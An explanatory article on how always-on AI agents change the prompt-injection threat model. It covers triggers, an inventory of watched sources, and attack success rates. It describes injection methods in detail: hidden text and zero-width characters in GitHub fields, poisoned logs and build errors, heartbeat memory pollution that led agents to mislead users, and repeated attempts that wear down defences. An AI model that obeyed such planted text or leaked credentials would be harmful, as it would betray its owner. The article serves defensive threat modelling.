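# Always-on AI agents and request-response assistants: how continuous monitoring changes the threat model

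## What an always-on agent is, and what prompt injection does to it

An always-on agent is an AI system that can act without a new message from its user. It runs continuously or is started by a timer or an event, and reads whatever its user told it to watch, such as a folder, a log, an inbox or a group chat. A request-response assistant reads and acts only in answer to a user's message. Both usually use a large language model (LLM), a neural network that continues a text one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Ordinary software around the model carries out the model's tool calls, such as a web search, a file edit or an outgoing email, and feeds the results back to it as more text.

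*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that repeatedly calls tools on a person's behalf to complete a task that person has specified. Most security work on agents was developed with this kind of agent in mind. Agents that start tasks on their own reached a wide public in early 2026 with the open-source framework OpenClaw. People run them for ordinary reasons, such as hearing about an urgent email without opening the inbox.

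### Two loops

One example of the request-response loop appears in Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, where a user wants to know why their electricity bill was $389.

1. The user writes the request.
2. The model reads it, and then reads what its tools fetch: old statements from the mailbox, the utility's portal, web pages about tariffs.
3. The model writes and runs scripts, compares usage with peak prices, and traces the cost to a heat pump that starts at about 4 p.m.
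4. The user reads the answer and can question it.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes the other loop, using the example of an agent that checks a share price every hour.

1. A trigger fires, in this case a timer.
2. Software gives the model a standing instruction, which the owner wrote on some earlier day, and the model reads the current price.
3. The model decides whether the price has crossed the owner's threshold.
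4. It sends a notification, or it stops. Other agents might at this point edit a file or answer a message.
5. The owner sees the notification, if there is one, perhaps hours later.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a background run reaches the model in almost the same way as a user's turn, with a system-generated prompt in place of the user's words. The two loops differ in what happens outside the model. When a user is present, the agent can ask what they meant or request confirmation before a sensitive step. In the background, it has nobody to ask, and the software filters what it shows the user.

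*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, examines OpenClaw's periodic wake-up, called heartbeat. It reports that when the model concludes that nothing needs attention, it returns a fixed reply that the software does not deliver by default. The chat window does not show the tool calls either, so an owner whose agent read forty messages overnight and found none urgent sees nothing in the morning. In the version the group tested, from January 2026, heartbeat runs also shared a session with the owner's ordinary conversation. A session is one continuous stretch of text that the model has in view, so whatever the agent read at 3 a.m. could still be in view when the owner sat down to talk to it.

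### One stream of text

A model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the text of every email or page that a tool has fetched. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing instructions into content that the model will read during a task. The model may follow them as though its user had given them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may well do so. He argues against the popular comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Engineers fixed SQL injection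 with queries that keep commands and input apart, so the database engine can never run the input. An LLM has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection completely.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They put hostile text where an application would retrieve it, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines, and already listed email to an automated assistant as one way to deliver it.

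Developers cannot simply forbid a model to take direction from what it reads, because users often want it to. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent that is asked to summarise an issue on the code-hosting site GitLab, finds that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both. The agent changed its task because of text it read, which is also how an injection works. They argue that the two cases differ in where the text came from and how far the task changes. Today's agents have little record of where a piece of text came from and who could have written it, which is called its provenance.

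Training and detection make a successful injection less likely, but if a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can still search for the 1% of cases it gets wrong. Google scans fetched content with several classifiers, acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt, and adds fixed rules outside the model about which addresses the agent may open. Such a rule is a gate, meaning a check in ordinary code that allows or refuses an action regardless of the model's output.

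### Borrowed authority

The harm an injection can do depends on the authority the agent holds. Computer security has an old name, the confused deputy, for a program tricked into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information. Hardy found no faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, and its code could not specify which one a given write relied on.

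An agent with access to a mailbox is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it can use its owner's authority on a target chosen by a stranger's email. Hardy's remedy was to tie each permission to the particular file it served. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies because he sees no equivalent remedy for them, only ways to make the confusion rarer and less harmful. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) describe owner-equivalent actions, which are messages or file changes that the agent makes on the owner's behalf and that look to everyone else like the owner's own.

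Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three capabilities that together create a risk of data theft: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could control, and a way to send data out. A mailbox tool can provide all three, since the inbox holds password resets, accepts mail from anybody and can forward it. Willison also counts loading an image or offering the user a link as ways to send data out. A link needs a person to click it, so it is less of a risk when nobody is there, but the other routes are as open as before.

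Many attacks do harm without stealing anything, so Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* replaces the last condition with any ability to change state or communicate externally, which includes deleting a folder. It advises that an agent combine no more than two of the three conditions within a session. Because the limit applies per session, it doesn't cover an agent that saves a stranger's text in a note during a session without access to secrets, then reads the note in a session that has access.

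### What a threat model lists

A threat model describes what a system has to withstand. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) centers its threat model on the adversary's identity, goals and access, and also covers what the system treats as trusted. In practice, a designer lists the assets, the attackers, how they could get in, and the harm they could cause.

For an agent that watches a small firm's inbox, the assets are the mail, the contact list, any stored passwords, the firm's standing with the people it writes to, and the money spent on each run of the model. The likely attackers are people whom Maloyan and Namiot call "untrusted-but-admitted". They have no account on the machine and no control over the model's supplier, but they can put text in front of the agent through a channel that the owner opened. They include anyone who emails the firm, posts in a group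 chat that the agent reads, or writes a web page that it fetches. Each channel is an entry point, and together the channels form the attack surface. Possible harms include leaked secrets, altered files, and money wasted on pointless runs.

In the email attack that Zhang and colleagues studied, the attacker sends a single message and gets no feedback. The attacker doesn't know which model will read the message, when it will be read, or whether the owner will be present, but can build a similar agent and test the attack on it first.

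### What a single-turn threat model takes for granted

Request-response assistants and always-on agents can have the same assets and the same attackers, but they differ in what the designer can trust. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses a model typical of the field, in which the agent receives a legitimate task from a user, makes a sequence of tool calls to complete it, and fetches the attacker's text along the way. In the attack as Greshake and colleagues first described it, the planted text also has no effect until a user prompts the model. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues call this an "interaction-time threat", one that enters and takes effect within the same execution, and they note that the common benchmarks mostly test a single session. David Kasabji, a threat-intelligence chief quoted in IT Pro's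 *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, similarly says that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends. These descriptions rest on four assumptions.

| Assumption | Request-response assistant | Always-on agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user starts each run | Holds; planted text waits for a request | A timer or event starts the run, and the event may be the attacker's own message |
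| The user chose the content | Holds in part; the user picks the page or inbox but not every line | The owner picked the source once, and strangers keep adding to it |
| The user sees the result | Holds for the answer, seldom for the tool calls | The owner may see only the alerts that the agent raises |
| The influence ends with the session | Holds unless the product has a memory | One session can span many runs, and notes, files and scheduled jobs outlast it |

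Request-response assistants, in the middle column, have weaknesses too. Somebody who asks for a summary of their inbox hasn't chosen who sent the emails in it. Zhang and colleagues add that modern personal agents hide their tool calls even in live conversation, to the point that developers treat it as a bug when those calls leak into the chat. Always-on operation therefore weakens the user's choice of content and view of the result, but both were already weak. The difference is clearer at the start of the run. When a new email triggers the agent, the sender decides when the agent reads it, and can pick an hour when the owner is asleep.

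A product may drop any one of these assumptions and keep the rest. A chat assistant with a memory never starts by itself, but what it read last month can shape today's answer. A nightly job may run without a user starting it, yet begin with a blank context and email its owner a full account of what it did. The influence of anything it read then ends with the run, unless the run changed something. A developer who launches a coding agent and goes to lunch has started the run and chosen the project, but does not see what the agent does until it finishes. An always-on agent may also have little power to act. On the scale that Shahriar and colleagues use, systems run from level 0, which only recommends, to level 3, which plans and executes with little or no human intervention. The same model can be used at either level. An agent that wakes every hour and can only alert its owner is always-on at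 level 0.

The term "always-on" is used in two senses. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as always-on if state kept from earlier sessions affects what it does now. This includes a chat assistant with a memory but excludes a monitor that runs all day and forgets everything between requests. If the test is instead whether the system can start without a message, the monitor qualifies and the chat assistant does not. People who disagree about whether "always-on" agents are more dangerous are therefore sometimes talking about different systems.

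On one of two readings of the change, an always-on agent is vulnerable to prompt injection like every other LLM application, but encounters attacks more often and with fewer people watching. The way prompt injection works supports this reading, since a CV that fools a recruiter's assistant on request should also fool it when it runs on a timer. A security team that holds this view can keep its existing tests and defences, and should focus on counting exposures and cutting permissions.

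On the other reading, the threat is of a different kind. Ding and colleagues call the move to persistent agents "a qualitative shift, not a quantitative one", because a safety argument about one clean run does not cover what earlier runs left behind. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, likewise holds that an injection confined to a session and one that reaches memory or another agent are "different threat models requiring different controls". The heartbeat experiments by Zhang and colleagues go further, because they needed no injected instructions. Agents running on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read forum posts during heartbeat runs. The posts made false but plausible recommendations and contained no commands for a filter to find. When a post carried a moderator's name and had approving comments below it, agents with a "bold" persona then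 misled their users in 61% of trials, and agents with a "skeptical" one did so in 17% or fewer. But all three studies delivered the posts by heartbeat, so the figures do not show how much better an agent would have done if its owner had asked it to read the same page.

If the first reading is right, a compromise should trace back to one bad run that a reviewer could have caught by examining it alone. Under the second reading, some attacks will succeed even though each run looks harmless on its own.

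## List what wakes the agent and who can write what it reads

Under either reading, a threat model for an always-on agent starts with an inventory of watched sources, meaning anything the agent reads on its own. Each source has one row, with answers to four questions.

1. What triggers the run that reads this source?
2. Who can put text there?
3. Does the owner ever see the raw text, or only the agent's account of it?
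4. What can the agent do in that run?

An inventory for a request-response assistant would list the user's message as the trigger in every row. The writers would be the same as for an always-on agent, since a stranger can email the owner whether the agent opens the inbox on request or on a timer.

Finding the writers takes the most work, because file permissions don't show everyone who supplies the text. Only the server program can write to a website's access log, for example, but it copies part of every visitor's request into the log, so every visitor supplies some of the text. Outside text means any text in a watched source that someone other than the owner could have written, whichever program put it there.

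### What wakes the agent

Current products use four kinds of trigger: timers, events, streams and ambient capture.

OpenClaw's heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, according to the documentation page *Heartbeat*. In mid-2026 the agent still read its checklist from a file in its workspace, and one entry OpenClaw suggested was a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. The current version stores the checklist with the scheduled job, and owners set up recurring work such as inbox review as separate automations. An owner with an inbox check and a calendar sweep therefore has two timers to list besides the heartbeat.

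The agent can still wake by itself when heartbeat is off. It also wakes when a shell command it left running in the background finishes, regardless of the heartbeat interval or the owner's active hours. An owner who limits heartbeat to the daytime may still get a run at 3 a.m. because a build ended then.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature called routines. A routine is a saved prompt with a set of repositories and connected services, and it runs on Anthropic's servers, so it keeps working when the owner's laptop is closed. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes three ways to start one: a schedule, a GitHub event such as a release or a new pull request (a proposed code change), and a web request from the owner's other software. The web request must carry a secret token and can include free text, such as the body of an alert. In one of Anthropic's examples, a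 monitoring tool sends an alert when errors pass a threshold, and the routine finds the likely cause in recent code changes and drafts a fix.

The token limits who can start that run, but not who wrote the text in the alert. If the alert quotes a visitor's malformed request, the visitor's words reach the routine. Owners can also filter which GitHub pull requests start a run by title, description or branch name, but the person who opens the pull request writes all three. Filtering by the author's username, or by a label that only maintainers apply, keeps strangers from starting a run.

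A stream trigger passes the agent each new line from a source as it appears. Claude Code gained one in April 2026 with its Monitor tool. When a user asks Claude to watch a log, a folder, a build or a live data feed, Claude usually writes a small script and runs it in the background. Each line the script prints becomes a new message in the conversation, and Claude reacts to it immediately, according to Anthropic's release notes. According to Anthropic's current tool reference, every watch has a deadline, five minutes by default and 30 at most, after which Claude gets a notice and can start the watch again. Plugins can also start watches automatically.

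Claude Code checks the watching command against the same permission rules as any other shell command, but those rules do not cover the lines the command prints later. Outsiders can still reach the agent through a script that passes on only lines containing "error", because they can cause an error by sending the server a bad request. A watch also tends to run inside a session the owner opened for other work, so outside text can arrive in the middle of that work.

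Ambient capture records what the owner does on the computer and turns it into notes for the agent. OpenAI offered this to some Mac users of its coding agent Codex as an opt-in preview. According to the feature's documentation, *Chronicle*, background agents summarised screen captures into text files that Codex could read in later sessions. OpenAI also warns there that this increases the risk of prompt injection, because Codex may follow malicious instructions on a site that the user only browsed.

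OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History on August 13, 2026. Vaughan, in *Computer History*, says the new feature takes no screenshots. It collects clicks, typing and switches between apps through the Mac interface that screen readers use, and OpenAI's servers summarise these events into memory files. Vaughan writes that it summarises typing by structure and does not keep the words, but Kaspersky, in *Dear diary*, says it reads the text on the screen and the text typed into fields. Kaspersky also cites forensics researchers' tests in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 logged events. OpenAI has kept its warning, and Help Net Security, in *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*, quotes the company giving the same example of a website with malicious instructions.

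The writers in an ambient capture row are all the people whose text appears on the owner's screen. The owner has at least had that text in front of them, but may not have read it. The run that writes the summary has little power, since Chronicle's background agents worked in a sandbox (an environment cut off from the rest of the computer). The last column should therefore describe the later session that reads the summary, because that session may be able to edit files and run commands.

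### Files, terminal output and system events

An agent that watches a folder reads file names as well as contents, and whoever made a file chose its name. A downloaded invoice brings in outside text even if the agent never opens it. A code change brings in a commit message, an author name and a branch name, and the person who made the change could set all three freely.

Many coding agents load rule files, which hold standing directions for a project, from the project folder and pass them to the model as instructions. *Takedown* (2025) found that every popular coding agent it examined did this, and all but one did so without telling the user. It also concedes that an attacker who controls the whole folder is relatively strong. But a developer who opens a stranger's project gives the stranger that control, and so does an agent that checks out a stranger's pull request. An inventory should list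 rule files in their own row, even when nobody asked the agent to watch them.

Terminal output can include text that other people wrote. An installer prints messages from a package's author. A failing test prints the text it failed on, and a command that contacts another team's server prints whatever error the server returns.

How a message reaches the agent can matter more than its wording. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents identical hostile text in one of three places: a static debugging file, a log relevant to the task, or the error returned when the agent ran something. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attack in 8.9% of trials with the file, 35.6% with the log and 93.3% with the error. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. In tests of commercial products, a wider set of attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code.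 The attacker in the study controls a running component that the victim's agent has to use, such as another team's server or test system. Far fewer people control such a component than can email the victim.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found the opposite in a similar test, where an error message in a project's code included an instruction to install an unrelated package. The agents refused in every run, because neither the project's dependency list nor its README mentioned the package, and the code it supposedly supplied was already there. The same agents trusted bad instructions much more when they came from the dependency list or the README. The agents in Fu and colleagues' tests may have had less to check against, since the errors described a service that somebody else ran. An agent that keeps rerunning a failing build receives outside text as the result of its own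 actions, so the inventory should mark build output as riskier than a log the agent only reads.

System events are records that software makes of its own activity, such as log lines, alerts and crash reports. People who run large systems give them to agents because responding to an incident involves a lot of translating between forms of information. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes staff turning tickets into queries, the results into hypotheses, and the hypotheses into fixes. An agent that takes over all of these steps needs to read the logs and be able to change the system.

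Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested whether text in cloud logs could take over such an agent. Applications typically record the user input that caused an error, so anyone who can trigger an error can write to the log without an account with the cloud provider. Shah put 32 attacks into realistic logs, error reports, build output and audit records, and ran eight models on each attack five times, intercepting their commands so that none took effect. Llama 3.3 70B issued the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not to carry out fixes, Llama still did so in 30% of trials, and no other model exceeded 2%.

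Shah's other results suggest that logs are riskier still. Sonnet recognised the injection in 72% of trials, yet issued some dangerous command of its own in 19%. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials on logs that contained no attack. Microsoft's injection detector caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both caught the same text without the log formatting. Shah ran the tests in April 2026, and newer models may resist better, but a log still belongs in the inventory even if a detector trained on other kinds of text screens it.

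In 2025, Pasquini and colleagues attacked IT-operations agents through telemetry, the measurements and records that a system emits about itself. Shahriar and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and got past three injection detectors. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence for a defence that cleans telemetry using knowledge of its structure. The defence blocked attacks planted through crafted requests without harming the agents' normal performance.

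### Messages, feeds and repositories

In their heartbeat study, Zhang and colleagues rated six channels that an agent might check in the background. Credibility cues are signs that make a text believable, such as a colleague's name. Stealth is the chance that the owner won't notice the text. In targeted delivery the attacker must reach a particular person, while in passive delivery the attacker posts something and waits for agents to come across it.

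| Channel | How often the agent meets it | Credibility cues | Severity | Cost to attacker | Stealth | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | High | Medium | Critical | Low | Medium | Targeted |
| Slack or Discord | High | High | Critical | Low | Low | Targeted |
| Social platforms | High | High | Medium | Low | High | Passive |
| News feeds | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Passive |
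| GitHub issues and pull requests | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Low | Targeted |
| Calendar invitations | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Targeted |

These ratings are worst-case judgements, and only the social-platform row is backed by experiments. The severity column rates how much harm a false belief could do, so the ratings might differ for hidden commands. The table still helps show whether the owner sees the raw text. Colleagues in a chat channel may spot a strange message, but nobody reads a whole social feed to check what an agent found in it.

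The low stealth rating for GitHub depends on the assumption that people can see what the agent sees. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption is often wrong. The paper studies automated workflows that call an AI agent at some step, on GitHub and on n8n, a platform for connecting online services. It assumes an attacker with no role in the project and lists the fields that such a person can fill in, including these:

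| Event | Text an outsider can supply |
|---|---|
| GitHub issue, discussion or comment | Title and body |
| GitHub pull request | Title, description, branch name, commit messages, file names, file contents |
| Push through a fork (a copy of the project) | Commit message, author's name, author's email address |
| GitHub wiki edit | Page name, title, edit summary, content |
| Email to an n8n workflow | Subject, sender, body, headers, attachments |
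| Web request or form sent to n8n | Body, address parameters, headers, uploaded files, hidden form fields |
| Telegram message to n8n | Text, details of the sender and chat, photos, voice messages, documents |

Control over a single short field can be enough to hijack an agent. SecurityWeek reported that researchers used a crafted pull request title to make Anthropic's automated security reviewer run commands and reveal credentials in its findings.

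Fendley and colleagues distinguish direct triggering, where the attacker's own comment or email starts the run, from indirect triggering, where a maintainer starts it after looking at the attacker's text. The maintainer can miss an attack because the attacker can hide instructions in parts of a page that GitHub does not display, such as comments in the page's source, or in zero-width characters. The attacker can also post harmless text, then edit it after the maintainer starts the run but before the agent fetches it. A filter on usernames or labels, like the ones for Claude Code's routines, therefore controls who starts the run but not who wrote what the agent reads.

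The group's tool found 4,174 GitHub workflows and eight n8n templates that an outsider could hijack, for example to leak credentials. The group confirmed attacks in private copies that contained made-up secrets and reported them to the vendors, several of which issued fixes.

The tool's method could also be used to check an inventory. The tool places a unique marker in each field that an outsider controls, runs the workflow, and looks for the markers in the text that reaches the model. To do a simple version by hand, an owner can open a test issue with a different nonsense word in each field, then search the agent's transcript for those words.

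### An inventory for a developer's agent

Suppose a developer maintains a public code library on GitHub and runs an always-on agent on a spare computer. The agent has three jobs. It answers issues and reviews pull requests as they come in, watches the build log and tries to repair failures, and checks the developer's inbox every 30 minutes for anything urgent. To save time, the developer gave it the same tools for all three jobs. It can run shell commands, push code and post comments from the developer's GitHub account, read and send mail, and save notes for itself.

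| Watched source | Trigger | Who can write there | Does the developer see the raw text? | What the agent can do in that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Event: new or edited text | Anyone with a GitHub account; the agent itself | Usually, but not hidden text or later edits | Use every tool; it needs only to label and comment |
| Pull requests | Event: opened or updated | Anyone with a GitHub account | The code, if they review it; seldom the commit details | Use every tool; it needs only to read code, run tests and comment |
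| Build log | Stream: each warning or error line | Authors of dependencies; authors of pull requests under test; services that the tests contact | Rarely, and only after a failure | Use every tool; it needs only to edit files, run the build and push to its own branch |
| Inbox | Timer: every 30 minutes | Anyone who knows the address; any website that sends notices to it | Only the mail they open, often after the agent has read it | Use every tool; it needs only to read mail and alert the developer |
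| Project rule files | None; loaded when a repository or build run starts | Anyone whose change the developer merges; the author of a pull request that the agent checks out | When merging, if they read that file | Use every tool, with these files as standing instructions |

The developer would probably have listed three sources from memory. The repository has separate rows for pull requests and issues because only pull requests bring code that the agent may run. The table includes the rule files because the agent reads them on its own, although people rarely think of them as something it watches.

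Outsiders can write to the build log even though none of them has an account on the computer, because the agent runs tests on strangers' pull requests and a test can print anything its author likes. The agent then receives that output as the result of its own command, the position in which Fu and colleagues' attacks worked best.

One outsider can also appear in several rows. GitHub emails the developer about new comments, so somebody who comments on an issue writes to both the issue tracker and the inbox. If the developer limits the GitHub trigger to known contributors, a stranger's comment will no longer start a run, but it will still reach the agent by mail within half an hour. After filling in the rows, it's worth going through the table again by person and listing every place each outsider's words can appear.

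The agent also writes some of what it reads. Its comments appear in the issue tracker, and its code changes start new builds. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, an agent under attack put the hostile text into a file that later influenced a fresh agent. If this developer's agent quotes a stranger's issue in a commit message, the quotation will appear under the developer's name, with nothing in the message to show that a stranger wrote it.

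The last column is nearly the same in every row. A stranger's issue can reach an agent that can send mail, although no issue requires an email. Products encourage this. For example, a new Claude Code routine includes all of its creator's connected services unless they remove some. Developers can see which permissions to cut by recording both what the agent can do and what the job needs.

The table also goes out of date. A new plugin may add its own watch, a new dependency lets another author write to the build log, and an update can change a trigger, as OpenClaw's did when it moved recurring checks out of heartbeat. These changes may not appear in the run history. Anthropic notes that a green status on a routine means only that the session started and ended without an infrastructure error, and that the owner has to open the transcript to learn what Claude did.

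## Estimate how often hostile text will reach the agent

The inventory records who could write to each watched source. A designer also needs to know how often attackers write there and how often the model then follows their instructions. Researchers and AI companies published enough measurements of both in 2026 to make a rough estimate.

### The attack window

The attack window is the time during which outside text can reach an agent with the authority to act on it. For a request-response assistant, the window opens when the user makes a request that leads the assistant to read outside text, and closes when the assistant finishes. If a user makes 20 such requests a day and each takes two minutes, the window is open for 40 minutes a day. A hostile comment can reach the assistant only if one of these requests leads it to read that comment, which may never happen.

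An agent that answers each new GitHub issue can receive hostile text at any time. An agent that checks an inbox every 30 minutes reads messages only during 48 short runs a day, but no message waits longer than half an hour, so the gaps make little difference to the sender. The attacker no longer has to wait for the user to open something, and can try again at any hour after a failure.

The definition includes the agent's authority to act. Outside text also reaches an agent that can only alert its owner, but the worst it can do is cause a false alert or suppress a real one.

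The number of items the agent reads grows with the window. For illustration, if a user makes 20 requests a day and the assistant reads three items for each, it makes 60 reads. An always-on agent that wakes 48 times a day and reads 25 items each time makes 1,200 reads, or 20 times as many. Many of those reads may be repeats. If the agent reads the 25 newest messages at each wake-up and only 100 new messages arrive in a day, it reads each message about 12 times. It then reads 100 different texts, the same number as an ordinary assistant asked every evening to summarise the day's mail. The always-on agent's added exposure comes mostly from text its owner would never have asked about, and from repeated chances for each hostile text to work.

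### The chance of at least one success

Call q the chance that a single item is hostile and also works on the model. The chance that the item does no harm is then 1 − q. If the items are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them do no harm is that number multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

After 100 tries (n = 100), P is 63% if q is 1% and about 10% if q is 0.1%. When n times q is small, P is close to n times q, so halving either n or q roughly halves the risk.

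The value of q is the share of items that are hostile multiplied by the rate at which hostile items succeed. In ordinary incoming text, the hostile share is tiny. But when an attacker targets one agent, every message the attacker sends is hostile, so q for those messages equals the success rate. Because q differs so much between these cases, it is worth estimating the share and the success rate separately.

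### How often the model obeys

AI companies report injection tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded at least once in 2.0% of cases. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 20.0% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any company other than Anthropic. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so its July figures are probably no longer its best.

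In October 2026, OpenAI's own tests gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile instruction, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). About 2.9% of indirect attempts therefore worked, compared with roughly one direct attempt in 10,000. The indirect rate matters more for an agent that reads other people's text all day. In August, the rates for the three GPT-5.6 models ranged from 2.94% to 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that these are shares of attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach. OpenAI's 2.9% also can't be ranked against Anthropic's 0.2%, because the two companies used different attacks.

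Most cards give a single per-attempt rate. Where a company has published rates for both single and repeated attempts, putting the single-attempt rate into the formula overestimates the rate for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for late 2025, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, tested on an agent that controls a computer through its graphical interface.

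| Model and date | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | 38% in 10, 99% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

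The overshoot comes from averaging success rates across texts. Suppose one hostile text in ten works 10% of the time and the other nine never work, so the average is 1% per attempt. An attacker who sends 100 different texts has a 63% chance of success, as the formula predicts. An attacker who sends one text 100 times has only a 10% chance, because there is a 90% chance that the text never works. An inbox agent that rereads the same message at every wake-up repeats attempts in this way, so its 1,200 daily reads give an attacker a much lower chance of success than 1,200 different messages would.

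Attacks that look different can still be repeats. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two automated attack tools against a small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then tried new attacks on it. At its worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers attribute this partly to tools that find one working trick and keep rewording it. The test was small and used only tasks that simple attacks could already break, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. A vendor's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how many different attacks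 it withstood.

Attempts are also not independent because attackers learn from earlier ones, which improves their chances. The same researchers trained agents to check that each action served the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on a public test bed, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. For these attackers, the success rate of the first attempt was a poor guide to that of the last.

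To improve in this way, an attacker needs to see the result of each attempt, and an always-on agent can produce results much sooner. 250 rounds of trial and correction take more than eight months against an assistant whose owner asks for a summary once a day, but just over five days against an agent that checks every half hour. An agent that replies publicly to every new issue could answer 250 times in an afternoon, and its comments show the attacker how close each attempt came. Email usually gives no such feedback, but the sender can practise on a copy of the agent.

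Attackers can also practice until they have a text that usually works. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automatic check decides which actions may run, and that Rehberger puts its success rate at 80%. At that rate, one attempt will usually succeed, and two would give a 96% chance of at least one success if they were independent.

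Attack success depends on the setting as well as the model. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, but more than one in six first attempts succeeded against the screen-control version. Later, VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running Opus 4.8, in 31.5% of attempts with the safeguards around the model switched off and in 0.5% with them on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, a strong result that is still consistent with a true rate of about 2%. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor that uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

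A designer should therefore not assume that a rate measured on one watched source applies to another. Fu and colleagues also found that coding agents obeyed an error message far more often than the same words in a file. If the model hasn't been tested with its actual tools and sources, 0.2% to several percent per attempt is a fair starting estimate for a leading model. The estimate should be much higher for a small or old model.

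### How often hostile text turns up

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) provides the best count of attacks on agents in a working environment. Its 142.7 million items include every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all, and about 47.6 million issues, pull requests and comments from an archive that goes back to August 2025.

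The researchers looked for text that GitHub does not display but that an agent receives, and found some in 4.9 million items. They did this instead of searching for suspicious phrases because, when they tried such a search on one month of data, 116 of the 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. Two language models screened the 4.9 million items. The researchers then removed text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

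Hidden text addressed to AI agents appeared in 2,281 items. Two thirds of these were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and 43 were attacks, meaning text intended to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. About one item in 3.3 million was an attack.

The attackers chose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed an agent that the project ran, usually the triage agent that labels and sorts new issues. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so their writers must have read the project's workflow files. One of these nine, on Google's gemini-cli project, was inside an ordinary-looking bug report. The most common aim, in 19 attacks, was to steal the agent's secrets.

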